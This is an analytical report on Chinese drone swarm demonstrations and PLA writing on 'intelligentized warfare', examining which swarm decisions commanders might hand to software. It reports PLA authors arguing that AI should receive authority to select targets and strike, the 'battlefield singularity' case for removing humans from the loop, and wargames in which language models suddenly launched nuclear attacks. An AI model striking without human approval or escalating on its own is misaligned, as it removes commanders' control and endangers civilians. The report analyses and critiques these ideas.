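# Chinese drone swarm demonstrations and the PLA's concept of intelligentized warfare

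## Drone swarms and the decisions a military can delegate to them

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small aircraft, that exchange information and adjust to one another while they carry out a task. Chinese companies and military institutes have shown swarms to the public in growing numbers since 2016, and have since added aircraft and ships that can launch them. Over the same years, officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have written about a coming "intelligentized" form of war, in which artificial intelligence shapes how armies find targets, plan and fight. The tests and writings raise the question of whether, in a war, PLA commanders would let a group of drones pick out targets and strike them without further human approval.

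The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, its highest command body. In August 2016 the commission's Equipment Development Department included "bee swarm" drones among the research topics it would fund, as Elsa Kania reported in China Brief's *Swarms at War* (2017). China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company, ran the best-known swarm tests. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university, develops and tests the algorithms that steer swarms.

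### What counts as a swarm

There is no settled definition of a drone swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) proposed a working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions in pursuit of a shared goal. The number of robots matters little under this definition, though some experts would call two machines a swarm and others want at least forty. The machines must communicate, or at least observe one another, and change their behaviour as a result.

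In most designs, no single drone runs the group. Each drone carries its own copy of the software and reacts to its neighbours and surroundings. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020) describes auctions as one way to coordinate them. If a drone fails during a search, each remaining drone calculates how well placed it is to take over the failed drone's area. The drones exchange these bids, and the best bidder takes the area. In a leader-follower scheme, one drone assigns tasks to the rest. A human operator can send orders to the whole group at once, to a few drones that lead squads, or to one central drone that tasks all the others.

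CETC describes a swarm in much the same terms, as drones that each control themselves, build their own network and gain abilities as a group by interacting. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the Party-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the company's description.

Intel's drone light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics fails this test because an external computer commanded all 1,218 drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli put the display's decision-making autonomy at zero. When a private Chinese company flew 1,000 drones at Guangzhou in early 2017, military experts in the Chinese press pointed to possible combat uses, but Kania found it unclear how sophisticated the display was.

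In a salvo, many drones attack at about the same time, each following its own guidance. When thirteen crudely built drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, some Western media called it the first swarm attack, but Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* called it a loose formation. Modern software makes salvos and swarms harder to tell apart, because one application can now send commands to many drones at once. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has pointed out, those drones need not communicate with each other.

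When a group of drones is remotely piloted, crews on the ground fly the aircraft and agree among themselves where each one goes. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping even a single US Predator drone in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. Much of the military appeal of a swarm is that it could add aircraft without a proportional increase in crew.

*Defining the Swarm* (2022), from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, concluded that an observer cannot tell whether a group's coordinated movement comes from collective intelligence or some other means of control. It therefore proposed that NATO define swarms by their visible behaviour and use separate terms for autonomy. That definition is sensible for a gunner who has to shoot the drones down, but it means that film of a Chinese swarm in neat formation reveals little about who or what makes its decisions.

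Swarms in the stricter sense have now reached the battlefield. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that no military had an operational swarm of this kind. Ukrainian forces have since used small squads of armed drones that determine among themselves which will attack first and when, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a newsletter report on the software behind them.

### Seven decisions in a swarm mission

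An armed swarm mission involves at least seven decisions that a commander can keep or hand to software:

1. Launch: whether to send the drones, when, and with what mission and weapons.
2. Routing: which path each drone flies, and how it avoids obstacles, defences and the other drones.
3. Division of tasks: which drones search, relay signals, jam or attack, and which take over when one fails.
4. Identification of targets: what an object on the camera or radar is, for example an army truck or a bus.
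5. Choice of target: which of the identified objects to attack, and in what order.
6. Strike approval: whether the drones may attack a particular target, or a defined set of targets.
7. Halting the attack: whether to call off a strike already under way.

People cannot make all seven decisions themselves once the group grows large. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of aircraft, one person cannot continuously choose routes, resolve collisions, assign objectives and recover broken radio links for every aircraft. Designers therefore give routing and much of the division of tasks to the drones, while a human sets the mission's aim and limits, handles exceptions and gives authorisation. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a technical survey, names such delegated functions as the key components of a working swarm: task allocation, communication, path planning and formation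 control.

A commander can let drones divide tasks among themselves without delegating decisions about targets. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which a human picks the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack it, and the drones work out which of them should do so based on how close each one is and what it carries.

Identification is easier to delegate without noticing. UNIDIR lists it, along with spacing and flight path, among the functions for which swarms rely on algorithms. An officer who approves a strike on "vehicle 4, military truck" is relying on a label that software attached. Unless the officer can see the image and has time to question the label, the software has already made part of the judgement.

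A commander can approve a strike on one truck, on a particular column of trucks, or, in advance, on every military truck inside an area. The wider the approval, the more of the target selection is left to the software, even though a human signed the order.

Operators need a working radio link to halt an attack remotely, and an opponent will try to jam it. The military must therefore decide before launch whether drones that lose the link will turn back or carry on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a related US Department of Defense rule, under which a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or request further input from the operator.

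A group of drones has group-level autonomy when it may divide tasks, choose targets or strike within a mission that a human has set, without a human deciding for each drone. This autonomy ranges from narrow, where the drones may only divide tasks among themselves, to broad, where they may also choose targets and strike them. A manufacturer that calls a swarm "autonomous" could mean either.

Military writers usually describe the human role in terms of a decision loop. A human in the loop decides each action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop supervises while the machine acts by itself, and can intervene. A human outside the loop sets the task and leaves the machine to carry it out.

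PLA authors have their own categories, and even American usage is looser than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. The US category for a human in the loop includes "fire and forget" missiles and weapons that attack a whole group of targets once an operator has selected the group. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggested dropping the loop language because it falsely implies that a human is watching continuously. The language is still useful for describing individual decisions. A single swarm can have a human outside the loop for routing, on the loop for identification and in the loop for strike approval, so applying any one of these terms to the whole mission would be misleading.

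### Capability, authority and practice

People who argue about autonomous weapons often offer evidence of capability, authority, or practice as proof of one of the others. Capability is what a system can do, authority is what its operators may let it do under their orders and rules, and practice is what units do with it in exercises and in combat.

According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can run an entire mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. By his account, users delegate less to the drone than it is able to do.

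Officers can misunderstand their own authority. In February 2021, a US colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the policy had no such requirement. A unit under such an officer would presumably have followed a stricter rule than the written one, so an outsider who had read only the written rule would have misjudged how the unit operated.

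Human control can also be weaker in practice than the rules require. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that operators of highly autonomous systems may lose track of the situation and grow complacent. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in civil emergencies, control depends on what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether they can override the machine, and how their organisation judges them afterwards. An operator who has two seconds for each approval and a superior who dislikes delay is formally in the loop but has little real control.

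Practice is the hardest of the three for outsiders to establish. A 2021 United Nations report described government forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between drone and operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the strikes.

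In this invented example, twenty identical drones set out against a convoy of army trucks. The table gives two sets of orders they might fly under, to show how much can change while the hardware stays the same.

| Decision | Strict orders | Loose orders |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Commander | Commander |
| Routing | Drones | Drones |
| Division of tasks | Drones | Drones |
| Identification of targets | Drones suggest, operator checks the images | Drones |
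| Choice of target | Operator | Drones, inside a set area |
| Strike approval | Operator, truck by truck | Commander, once, before launch, for all army trucks in the area |
| Halting the attack | Operator; drones turn back if the link fails | Drones, when time runs out or they reach the edge of the area |

While the convoy stays on the road, the two missions may look the same and end the same way. They differ if the trucks scatter and some enter a village. Under the strict orders, the drones circle, send pictures and wait. Under the loose orders, they keep searching and attack anything their software classifies as an army truck, including trucks that were never part of the convoy. Just Security describes a similar problem, in which a swarm is sent against a tank formation that breaks up before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the original approval covers hunting individual tanks,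 and unclear who would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

### Why state television is the main source

A film crew at the launch site could not tell which set of orders the twenty drones were flying under. This matters a great deal in the Chinese case because film is most of the evidence outsiders get. The PLA and the state-owned firms control access to their tests, and the Party controls China Central Television (CCTV), which broadcasts them. A US Air Force study reported by FlightGlobal found that China's leaders had given few public signs of how they see the potential of swarms.

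Specialists depend on the same channels. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter 2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, draws on PLA journals, technical journals of the defence industry and Party-controlled media. Its source for CETC's May 2021 test of a launcher for up to 200 drones is a CCTV broadcast in which a PLA Air Force professor praised the test. CCTV's military channel also publicised the 2026 tests of CETC's newer systems.

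Several reports can therefore come from one broadcast. In October 2026, CCTV released footage of PLA units shooting at a drone swarm in a drill. *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (Feng, 2026), a Global Times article, relied on that broadcast for its account of the drill, using CCTV's pictures and its quotation from a soldier along with a comment from a Chinese military expert.

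Such footage is decent evidence that a launcher works and that drones flew together, but it is weak evidence about their software and rarely shows who has authority over their decisions. CETC warned in September 2026 that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective", and named five capabilities by which to judge a swarm: survivability, situational awareness, planning and decision-making, execution of the mission, and learning. All five concern what the drones can do, and Global Times's summary does not mention who approves a strike. Some footage is also simulated. When CETC announced its flight of 67 drones in November 2016, media reports included a sequence in which a swarm hunted down a missile launcher and dived on it. Kania noted in China Brief that this sequence was computer-generated.

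## What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

PLA authors divide modern war into three ages. In mechanized warfare, engines replaced muscle, and armies competed on mobility, range and firepower. In informatized warfare, networks joined tanks, ships and aircraft into a single system, and the advantage went to the side that gathered information and kept it from the enemy. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the third age, in which artificial intelligence takes over part of the thinking. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study for CNA, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), found that PLA authors distinguish it from informatized warfare by the role of people, since AI does some of the jobs that computers previously helped people do.

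### How the term became official

The idea is older than the current boom in AI. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, published a book on it in the early 2000s, according to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Interest grew after March 2016, when Google's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Researchers from the PLA's leading academies met to discuss what the match meant for military command. A later commentary in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

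The PLA had come late to informatization, and Kania found that it feared another "generational gap" with the US military. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, spoke of overtaking on the bend and warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". Because the PLA was behind, it had an interest in believing that warfare was about to change, and this probably explains some of the confidence in these writings.

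On 18 October 2017, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". This put the leader's backing behind an idea that theorists had been discussing, but the phrase did not specify what the PLA should build. At the next congress, in 2022, Xi was more specific, calling for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The PLA Navy's newspaper ran a series on intelligent warfare and the meaning of Xi's call, and Erickson (2024) drew attention to English translations of the series.

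The Chinese government's 2015 white paper based the country's military strategy on "informatized local wars", according to Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022). In its 2019 white paper, the government adopted the idea of intelligentized warfare as a forecast, writing that war was still evolving towards informatized warfare and that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon".

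The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a core textbook for senior officers, went beyond the forecast and called for equipment. Joel Wuthnow's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021) compares it with the 2017 edition. The textbook's editors gave the shift from informatization to intelligentization as one reason for the revision, and most chapters on the individual services now list intelligentized capabilities to develop. The navy chapter, for example, calls for research on "intelligentized equipment". The book still describes the wars China should expect as "informationized local wars", with intelligentized features that are becoming more apparent.

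That official label was still in use in December 2024, when Chai and Hsieh (2024), two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, wrote in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* that the PLA might change its guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones.

### Which texts carry the most weight

These sources differ greatly in authority, though Western reports often quote them side by side as if each expressed the PLA's view. The table ranks them from most to least authoritative.

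| Text | Who stands behind it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence white papers | The State Council Information Office | The government's official position, in general terms |
| *Science of Military Strategy* | The Academy of Military Sciences (2013 edition) and the National Defense University (2020 edition) | Teaching material for senior officers, close to doctrine but not doctrine itself |
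| *China Military Science* | The Academy of Military Sciences | A professional journal in which PLA researchers develop ideas |
| PLA Daily opinion pieces | Individual officers and academics, whose work editors check against military and Party positions | Evidence of what officers may propose in public, not of what the PLA has adopted |

The military strategic guidelines, China's actual military strategy, rank above all of these, but the Central Military Commission has not published them in recent years. Wuthnow thinks the textbook's writers probably had access to the guidelines or to other classified material, which is the main reason to take the textbook seriously.

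The authoritative texts contain little about delegation. The 2013 and 2020 editions of the *Science of Military Strategy* praise unmanned warfare but do not discuss the autonomy it would need. The PLA may not have decided, it may have decided in secret, or the editors may have seen autonomy as a technical matter for others, so the omission is not evidence of either a permissive or a strict policy. Almost everything outsiders know about Chinese military thinking on strike approval therefore comes from the sources in the lower half of the table.

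### Why PLA authors rarely define it

Most of the PLA writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan read describe intelligentized warfare without defining it. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, noted in 2021 that the PLA had not adopted a definition. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* describes shared themes rather than a formal plan.

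One obstacle to a precise definition is that PLA authors disagree about how new this form of war would be, and Iida sets out their positions. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University compare AI to gunpowder and the steam engine, inventions that made existing armies obsolete. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare". Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a position between these, describing it as a higher level of informatized warfare that could become a revolution if AI develops far enough. An author who defined the term precisely would have to choose one of these positions before anyone knows how the technology will develop.

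PLA authors also use the term loosely. Kania points out that they apply it both to the transformation of the whole force and, as an adjective, to any device with some AI in it. The definitions that exist tend to be just as broad. Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote one that describes the extensive use of AI to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence" across military affairs. That covers both a program that orders spare parts and a swarm that picks its own targets.

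Jia and Wang (2020), two civilian academics in Beijing, reject the claim that intelligentized warfare is a new form of war. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), they argue that current AI is a tool for processing data according to explicit rules. It makes each unit more capable and unmanned units cheaper, allows decentralised networks to form at the tactical level, and speeds up decisions. In their view, the result is a more effective kind of informatized war. Their argument is still largely consistent with the enthusiasts' practical predictions, including faster combat and more loosely controlled drones.

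### The CNA survey

Pollpeter and Kerrigan made the most systematic study of what Chinese writers were claiming. They searched six Chinese outlets for the terms "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" in articles published from the day of Xi's 2017 speech to 1 December 2020. They found 52 articles and coded each by theme. PLA Daily published 69 per cent of them, and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote more than a quarter.

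The most common theme was cooperation between humans and machines, which appeared in 34 articles, followed by data, algorithms or computing power in 31. Only 11 discussed ethical problems. Most authors wanted people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but expected them to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people altogether. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA was still debating the basic features of intelligentized warfare and would probably have to agree on them before it could write doctrine.

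The survey shows what the PLA's press was willing to print in those three years. It is a poorer guide to weapons programmes, because newspaper articles often leave out the engineering. One author, for example, repeated unnamed media reports that the US military had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender. The search terms also favoured supporters of the concept, since officers who doubted it had less reason to use its vocabulary. And a count of articles does not show which authors are influential.

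### Four claims about future war

PLA authors expect machines to set the pace of combat. They base this on the "OODA loop", the American strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Informatized forces moved information faster, but people still had to digest it. Intelligentized forces would speed up the whole cycle and cut the time for some decisions from seconds to milliseconds. Some PLA writers in the CNA survey add that such speed would favour whoever strikes first.

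Critics within the PLA reply that speed is of little use if the software's assessment of the situation is wrong. Luo Fengqi argued in PLA Daily in 2020 that AI based on deep learning is hard to interpret and "extremely vulnerable to attacks" through its data. The AlphaGo comparison is also weaker than it looks, because both Go players see the whole board, while a commander works from partial reports, some of them planted by the enemy. Software that decides in milliseconds also leaves officers less time to notice its mistakes.

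Another common prediction is that humans and machines will make decisions together, because machines are fast, precise and tireless, while people are inventive and can handle the unexpected. Xu Chunlei and colleagues, whose PLA Daily article Iida summarises, imagine a "command brain" that combines the two. The Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war also supports this view.

Other PLA writers doubt that the partnership can last. Dong Jianmin wrote in 2019 that the battlefield would change faster than the human brain could process. Li Minghai of the National Defense University took AlphaGo's victory as a sign that self-improving networks would eventually take people "out of the loop". Even if the partnership does last, "deciding together" could describe either an officer who chooses between three plans drawn up by software or one who watches the software choose.

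The writers in the CNA survey were unusually united on unmanned systems, and all who addressed the subject expected AI to reduce the need for people on the battlefield. Machines can wait for months in the deep sea or in space, and no one dies when they are lost. These writers discussed swarms more than any other type of unmanned operation. Tao Liang, writing in the Party newspaper Study Times in 2018, described thousands of cheap drones attacking together until they exhaust an expensive air defence system. Ditter, who studied Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024, found a strong intent to move faster in this field but noted that China had largely lagged behind the leading military powers in research on autonomous swarms.

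By contrast, Li Minghai concluded that if AI makes each unit more effective, an army should need fewer and smaller units to get the same result. Tao himself expected "wars of attrition of swarms", in which both sides have swarms. Cheap drones would then lose their price advantage because they would be used up against other cheap drones, and the outcome may depend on whose factories can replace losses for longer.

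Finally, PLA authors expect to win by disrupting the enemy's whole system, with less need to destroy its forces piece by piece. This idea follows from informatized warfare, in which networks hold an army together and an attacker who paralyses its command can make intact tanks and ships useless. The 2013 textbook already recommended cyberattacks for this purpose. AI adds new targets, including the data and algorithms behind the enemy's decisions and the enemy commander's mind. CSBA describes a "cognitive confrontation" in which PLA leaders would wear down their opponents by deciding better and faster. A paper published by Japan's Ministry of Defense identifies direct control of the enemy's will as the core of the concept.

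When thirteen drones attacked Russian forces in Syria, Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of six of them. One of the surveyed authors called this a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain". The incident also shows that a military can lose control of its own drones. Chen Dongheng and Dong Junlin wrote in PLA Daily in 2019 that military AI depends on electricity, networks and command centres, all of which an enemy can attack. CSBA adds that the PLA's plans appear to rest on a highly centralised decision-making process. Greater reliance on such a system would leave the PLA more vulnerable to an opponent that disrupts it first.

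### The battlefield singularity

Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College took the claim about tempo furthest. In an article of 18 March 2016, days after AlphaGo's victory, Chen argued that combat might reach a "singularity", a point beyond which people can no longer keep up with it. Kania brought the idea to Western readers. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI shortens every stage of the decision cycle, from noticing a target to acting on it.
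2. The side that decides faster takes the initiative, so each side must match the other's speed.
3. Human thought has a speed limit, and machines will pass it.
4. Beyond that point, a commander who insists on making every combat decision will lose to one who does not.

Chen concluded that commanders would move from in the loop to on the loop, while keeping ultimate authority.

The first premise has good support where the task is narrow and the data are clean, as in sorting radar tracks. The support is weaker where the enemy is jamming sensors or planting false signals, for the reasons Luo gave.

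The second premise holds only when deciding is the slow part of the job. A drone that cruises at 100 kilometres an hour needs twelve minutes to fly 20 kilometres, so cutting the decision to launch it from ten seconds to a millisecond makes almost no difference to when it arrives. Faster decisions matter more in defence against incoming missiles, where a few seconds can determine whether an interceptor hits. Kania notes that air defence and ship-based missile defence already involve a high degree of automation.

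Few people would dispute that, in a single engagement, fighting could move faster than humans can think, as the third premise holds. The premise may not hold for a whole campaign, because armies still have to move fuel, ships and ammunition.

The fourth premise leaves out the option of approving a defined set of targets before the fighting starts.

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that approving targets one at a time fails in the fastest kinds of combat, not that commanders must give up strike approval. Commanders could still approve each target in slower missions, such as an attack on ships in port.

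However, the argument undermines Chen's reassurance about ultimate authority. A supervisor too slow to make a decision is usually too slow to veto it. At machine speed, a human on the loop could do little except watch, and the commander would influence events mainly through the orders issued before launch. The breadth of those orders should therefore matter a great deal to anyone who accepts the singularity.

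Some PLA researchers openly support giving AI the authority to attack. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote in PLA Daily in 2019 that the transfer of tactical authority to AI, including the authority to choose targets and permit attacks, was accelerating. According to Iida, they reasoned that people react too slowly. They wanted to give this authority to systems for air defence, missile defence and network defence, where the argument about speed is strongest. They wanted humans to keep direct command, even of tactical actions, when an operation was politically sensitive, had special objectives or took place in a complex environment. An attack on foreign warships would presumably count as politically sensitive.

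The American analyst Paul Scharre also uses the word "singularity" for this possibility in *Hyperwar*. Kania found that PLA authors had taken the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" from American debates. She thought it significant that PLA thinkers openly discussed taking people out of the loop, but doubted in 2017 that the PLA had reached a consensus or was about to adopt full autonomy, partly because its commanders prefer to keep control at the top.

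### PLA writing in 2025 and 2026

Newer PLA writing is more practical. The English translator of a PLA Daily article on advanced AI says that in 2025 and 2026, PLA authors turned to topics such as procurement, military uses of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, and how to build AI into command and surveillance networks. The Center for China Analysis's *PLA Watch #6* (2025) highlighted a call for a drone strategy among the PLA writings it reviewed that June.

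On 17 March 2026, PLA Daily ran an article on "winning by quantity" in swarm operations. In *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, an analysis for the US Army War College, McCauley connects the article with autonomous systems and large-scale drone use. The article's theme is close to Tao's 2018 argument and far from Li Minghai's expectation of fewer, smaller units. One opinion piece does not settle that dispute, but it suggests that some writers in the PLA's own newspaper still favor mass.

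The translated article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), looks further ahead to how artificial general intelligence (AI on a par with human intelligence) would affect war. Rong and Hu both teach at the National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was also the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so this opinion is better informed than most in the newspaper.

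Rong and Hu address how first strikes by AI-enabled forces might escalate a conflict, a subject on which Pollpeter and Kerrigan had found no Chinese discussion a few years earlier. Rong and Hu write that advanced AI would favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence, and that this would raise the risk of war. They also mention research wargames in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks.

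Rong and Hu describe a dilemma over strike approval. If commanders refuse to give AI the authority to fire, its value as a deterrent falls sharply, but if they agree, they place human lives in the hands of machines that have no relation to them. Rong and Hu do not choose between these options. They insist later in the article that AI "must remain subject to human control", but do not specify whether that means approving each target, approving a set of targets in advance, or only being able to call off an attack.

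## How PLA authors divide decisions between commanders and swarms

Authors who write about drone swarms have to be more specific about human control than Rong and Hu were, because engineers cannot program a swarm without knowing which decisions the drones may make.

Chen and Stewart examined this literature in an April 2025 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force think tank. They found that PLA authors stress autonomy for non-lethal functions. They found no paper on swarms that described an autonomous kinetic strike, meaning a physical attack that drones carry out without human approval. The PLA authors differed on what a human supervisor must do and whether the supervisor's role is permanent.

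### Li Jiafu's categories and Hua Ji's stages

In 2018, Li Jiafu sorted uncrewed operations into those with a human in the loop, on the loop and outside the loop. The labels match the American ones, but Li's "on the loop" is stricter because it requires a human to step in for strikes, while the American definition requires only that a human be able to.

Suppose a group of drones finds a radar while the officer supervising them is busy with another problem. Under the American meaning of "on the loop," the drones may attack because nobody has stopped them, but under Li's they have to wait. A reader who sees the term in a translated PLA article could easily assume the author was more permissive than he was.

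Li's requirement becomes hard to meet as the swarm grows. One Chinese launch vehicle that Ditter describes can launch 48 drones at a time. If all 48 found targets within the same two minutes, an officer approving each strike separately would have two and a half seconds per strike. The obvious remedy is to approve targets in batches, but requiring a human to step in does not limit how many targets a batch can include.

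In 2023, Hua Ji described a sequence of three stages that ends in autonomous machine operations, which makes the human role look temporary. Li's categories, by contrast, can exist side by side indefinitely, so a commander could keep strikes under human approval while software takes over the flying.

Hua's sequence is still a forecast and does not authorize any unit to act. The final stage could also come soon for routing but never for strike approval.

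Yuan Yun and colleagues divided authority by level of command. They would let AI authorise attacks in fast tactical actions such as missile defence. Iida reports that they would transfer only part of the authority to AI at the campaign level, where staffs plan operations, assign duties, select targets and allocate resources. At the strategic level, AI would only assist. Humans would decide on personnel, when to start and end the fighting, and the use of weapons that can cause mass casualties, and they would keep the final say however good the software became.

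A swarm attack is a tactical action, so this scheme puts it at the level where software has the most freedom. That freedom may be narrow in practice, since a campaign staff that gives a swarm a list of six radar sites has already done most of the target selection. Yuan and colleagues' tactical examples were also all defensive, and a system that shoots down incoming missiles can identify its targets much more easily than a swarm that searches a coastline for launchers.

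Other PLA authors also disagree about the strategic level. Li Minghai forecast that networks would take people out of the loop, including for strategic decisions. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces replied, in effect, that only people can act on their own initiative and that they will remain the decisive factor in war. Both were discussing what machines may eventually be able to do, and neither specified what a swarm may attack in the near term.

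### Command by intervention

Chen and Stewart also describe "command by intervention", in which the commander sets the task, the machines carry it out, and the commander steps in when necessary. The commander therefore does not have to direct every aircraft.

Under command by intervention, drones act unless the commander stops them, rather than waiting for his approval. The two arrangements can look identical when little is happening and radio links are good. Once an enemy jams the links, the commander can neither approve nor intervene, so drones that need approval stop while drones under command by intervention continue.

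A commander can combine the two, roughly as in Li's category for a human on the loop. The drones choose routes and divide up the search unless someone intervenes, but they hold their fire until someone approves an attack. An enemy can then prevent the attack by jamming the approval, without shooting down any drones. A commander who expects heavy jamming therefore has reason to approve targets before launch, in terms broad enough to cover whatever the drones may find.

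Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give another argument for loosening direct control. In *Research on key technologies and development trends of manned/unmanned cooperative systems*, they wrote that commanders can no longer rely on human thinking and physical strength alone in fast, intense and complex operations. The researchers work at the PLA's Information Support Force, its engineering university and NUDT, so they are close to military communications. Their argument is a good reason to stop steering drones one by one, but a weaker reason for command by intervention, because a commander who is too slow to steer the drones would also be slow to veto their actions.

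### Goose flock, bee swarm and mothership

Chen and Stewart identify three forms of swarm combat in Chinese writing: the goose flock, the bee swarm and the mothership. The names describe how the aircraft fly and arrive more than who approves a strike, but each form makes some decisions easier to delegate than others.

An article in PLA Daily (2023) proposed that crewed platforms lead the uncrewed vehicles that fight alongside them. The crewed platform would assign a task by specifying a starting state, an end state and limits on what the uncrewed vehicles may do in between. The uncrewed vehicles would then hold formation, evade threats and carry out their orders with relative autonomy.

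Under this arrangement, the drones handle routing and the crew decides the purpose of the mission. The author also wanted the drones to carry weapons, as an extension of the crewed vehicle's "arm", but under that vehicle's orders. The author judged that uncrewed platforms had a low level of intelligence and autonomy in 2023, and worried about relying entirely on crews to control them in a violent and fast-changing fight, where a pilot dodging missiles has little attention left for six other aircraft.

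Chinese researchers have been working on this division since at least 2013. China Brief cites a paper from that year by researchers affiliated with the navy's equipment department on how to distribute decisions within a formation of crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

A bee swarm consists of many small drones that organise themselves. They handle their own routing and, with no leader to assign tasks, divide the work among themselves. The research topics that the Central Military Commission's equipment department funded from 2016 match this description. For "bee swarm" drones, they included self-organising networks, positioning within the swarm and resistance to jamming. The list also included monitoring and control technology, so the department wanted to be able to supervise the swarm as well as have it run itself.

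A swarm that divides up its own tasks usually has to identify its own targets too. Drones cannot share out targets that they have not labelled, and if they must wait for a human to label each one, they lose much of the speed that made self-organisation attractive. The department's list included a separate topic on identifying targets in remote-sensing data with deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and reward. If a bee swarm identifies its own targets and divides them among its members, the only substantial decision left for a human is whether to attack.

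In the mothership form, a larger aircraft carries the small drones towards the target area and releases them. The best-known example is China's Jiutian, which is itself uncrewed. This form is mainly a method of delivery, and the drones could fly as geese or as bees after release. A human could decide when and where to release them and send the order by radio, or leave that decision to the mothership's software. A mothership near the fight may also give the drones a shorter radio link, which is harder to jam. Having an officer aboard, or a reliable connection to one, makes it easier to keep a human in charge of approving strikes. If an uncrewed mothership is out of contact, the short link does not connect the drones to a human.

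### Four ways for a swarm to coordinate

How drones coordinate affects where humans can make decisions. Scharre distinguishes four models, which Chen and Stewart apply to the PLA. In central coordination, every drone reports to one planner, which assigns all the tasks. In hierarchical coordination, squad leaders direct small groups and report to a higher controller. In consensus coordination, the drones agree on a plan among themselves by voting or by auction. In emergent coordination, each drone follows simple rules for reacting to its neighbours, as birds and insects do, and these reactions produce the group's behaviour without a plan.

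Scharre's models describe coordination and not authority, but each has consequences for strike approval.

| Model | Where a human can approve strikes | What happens when links fail |
|---|---|---|
| Central | At the planner, before it sends out attack orders | Drones that lose the planner receive no new tasks |
| Hierarchical | At the top, or at each squad leader | A squad can continue under its own leader |
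| Consensus | In the software, which can bar drones from bidding for a strike until a human has approved it | The group may split into parts that settle on different plans |
| Emergent | Mainly before launch, through the rules, the area and the permitted targets | Little changes, because each drone needs only what it can sense nearby |

The coordination models that best survive jamming also make it hardest to approve individual strikes. If thirty drones are sent against three radars, a central planner can show an officer a list that assigns ten drones to each, and the officer can remove a radar that stands next to a hospital. With emergent coordination there is no list, because the drones divide themselves among the radars as they arrive. The officer can protect the hospital only by excluding the area beforehand.

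Chinese sources include elements of several models of control. Li Minghai's "cloud brain" is close to central coordination: it would link dispersed units, gather their information and direct them. He expected the network to reconfigure itself quickly after a cyberattack. If it can, that would answer the usual objection that a central planner is a single point of failure. The 2023 article in PLA Daily describes a hierarchy with a crewed vehicle at the top.

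CETC said that its 67-drone swarm in 2016 used "dynamic centerless networks", in China Brief's translation. The phrase describes communications and doesn't establish that the drones made decisions by consensus or emergence. A network without a centre can carry messages between any two drones and still deliver orders from a single planner. To tell which model the drones used, an outsider would have to know which of them could assign tasks.

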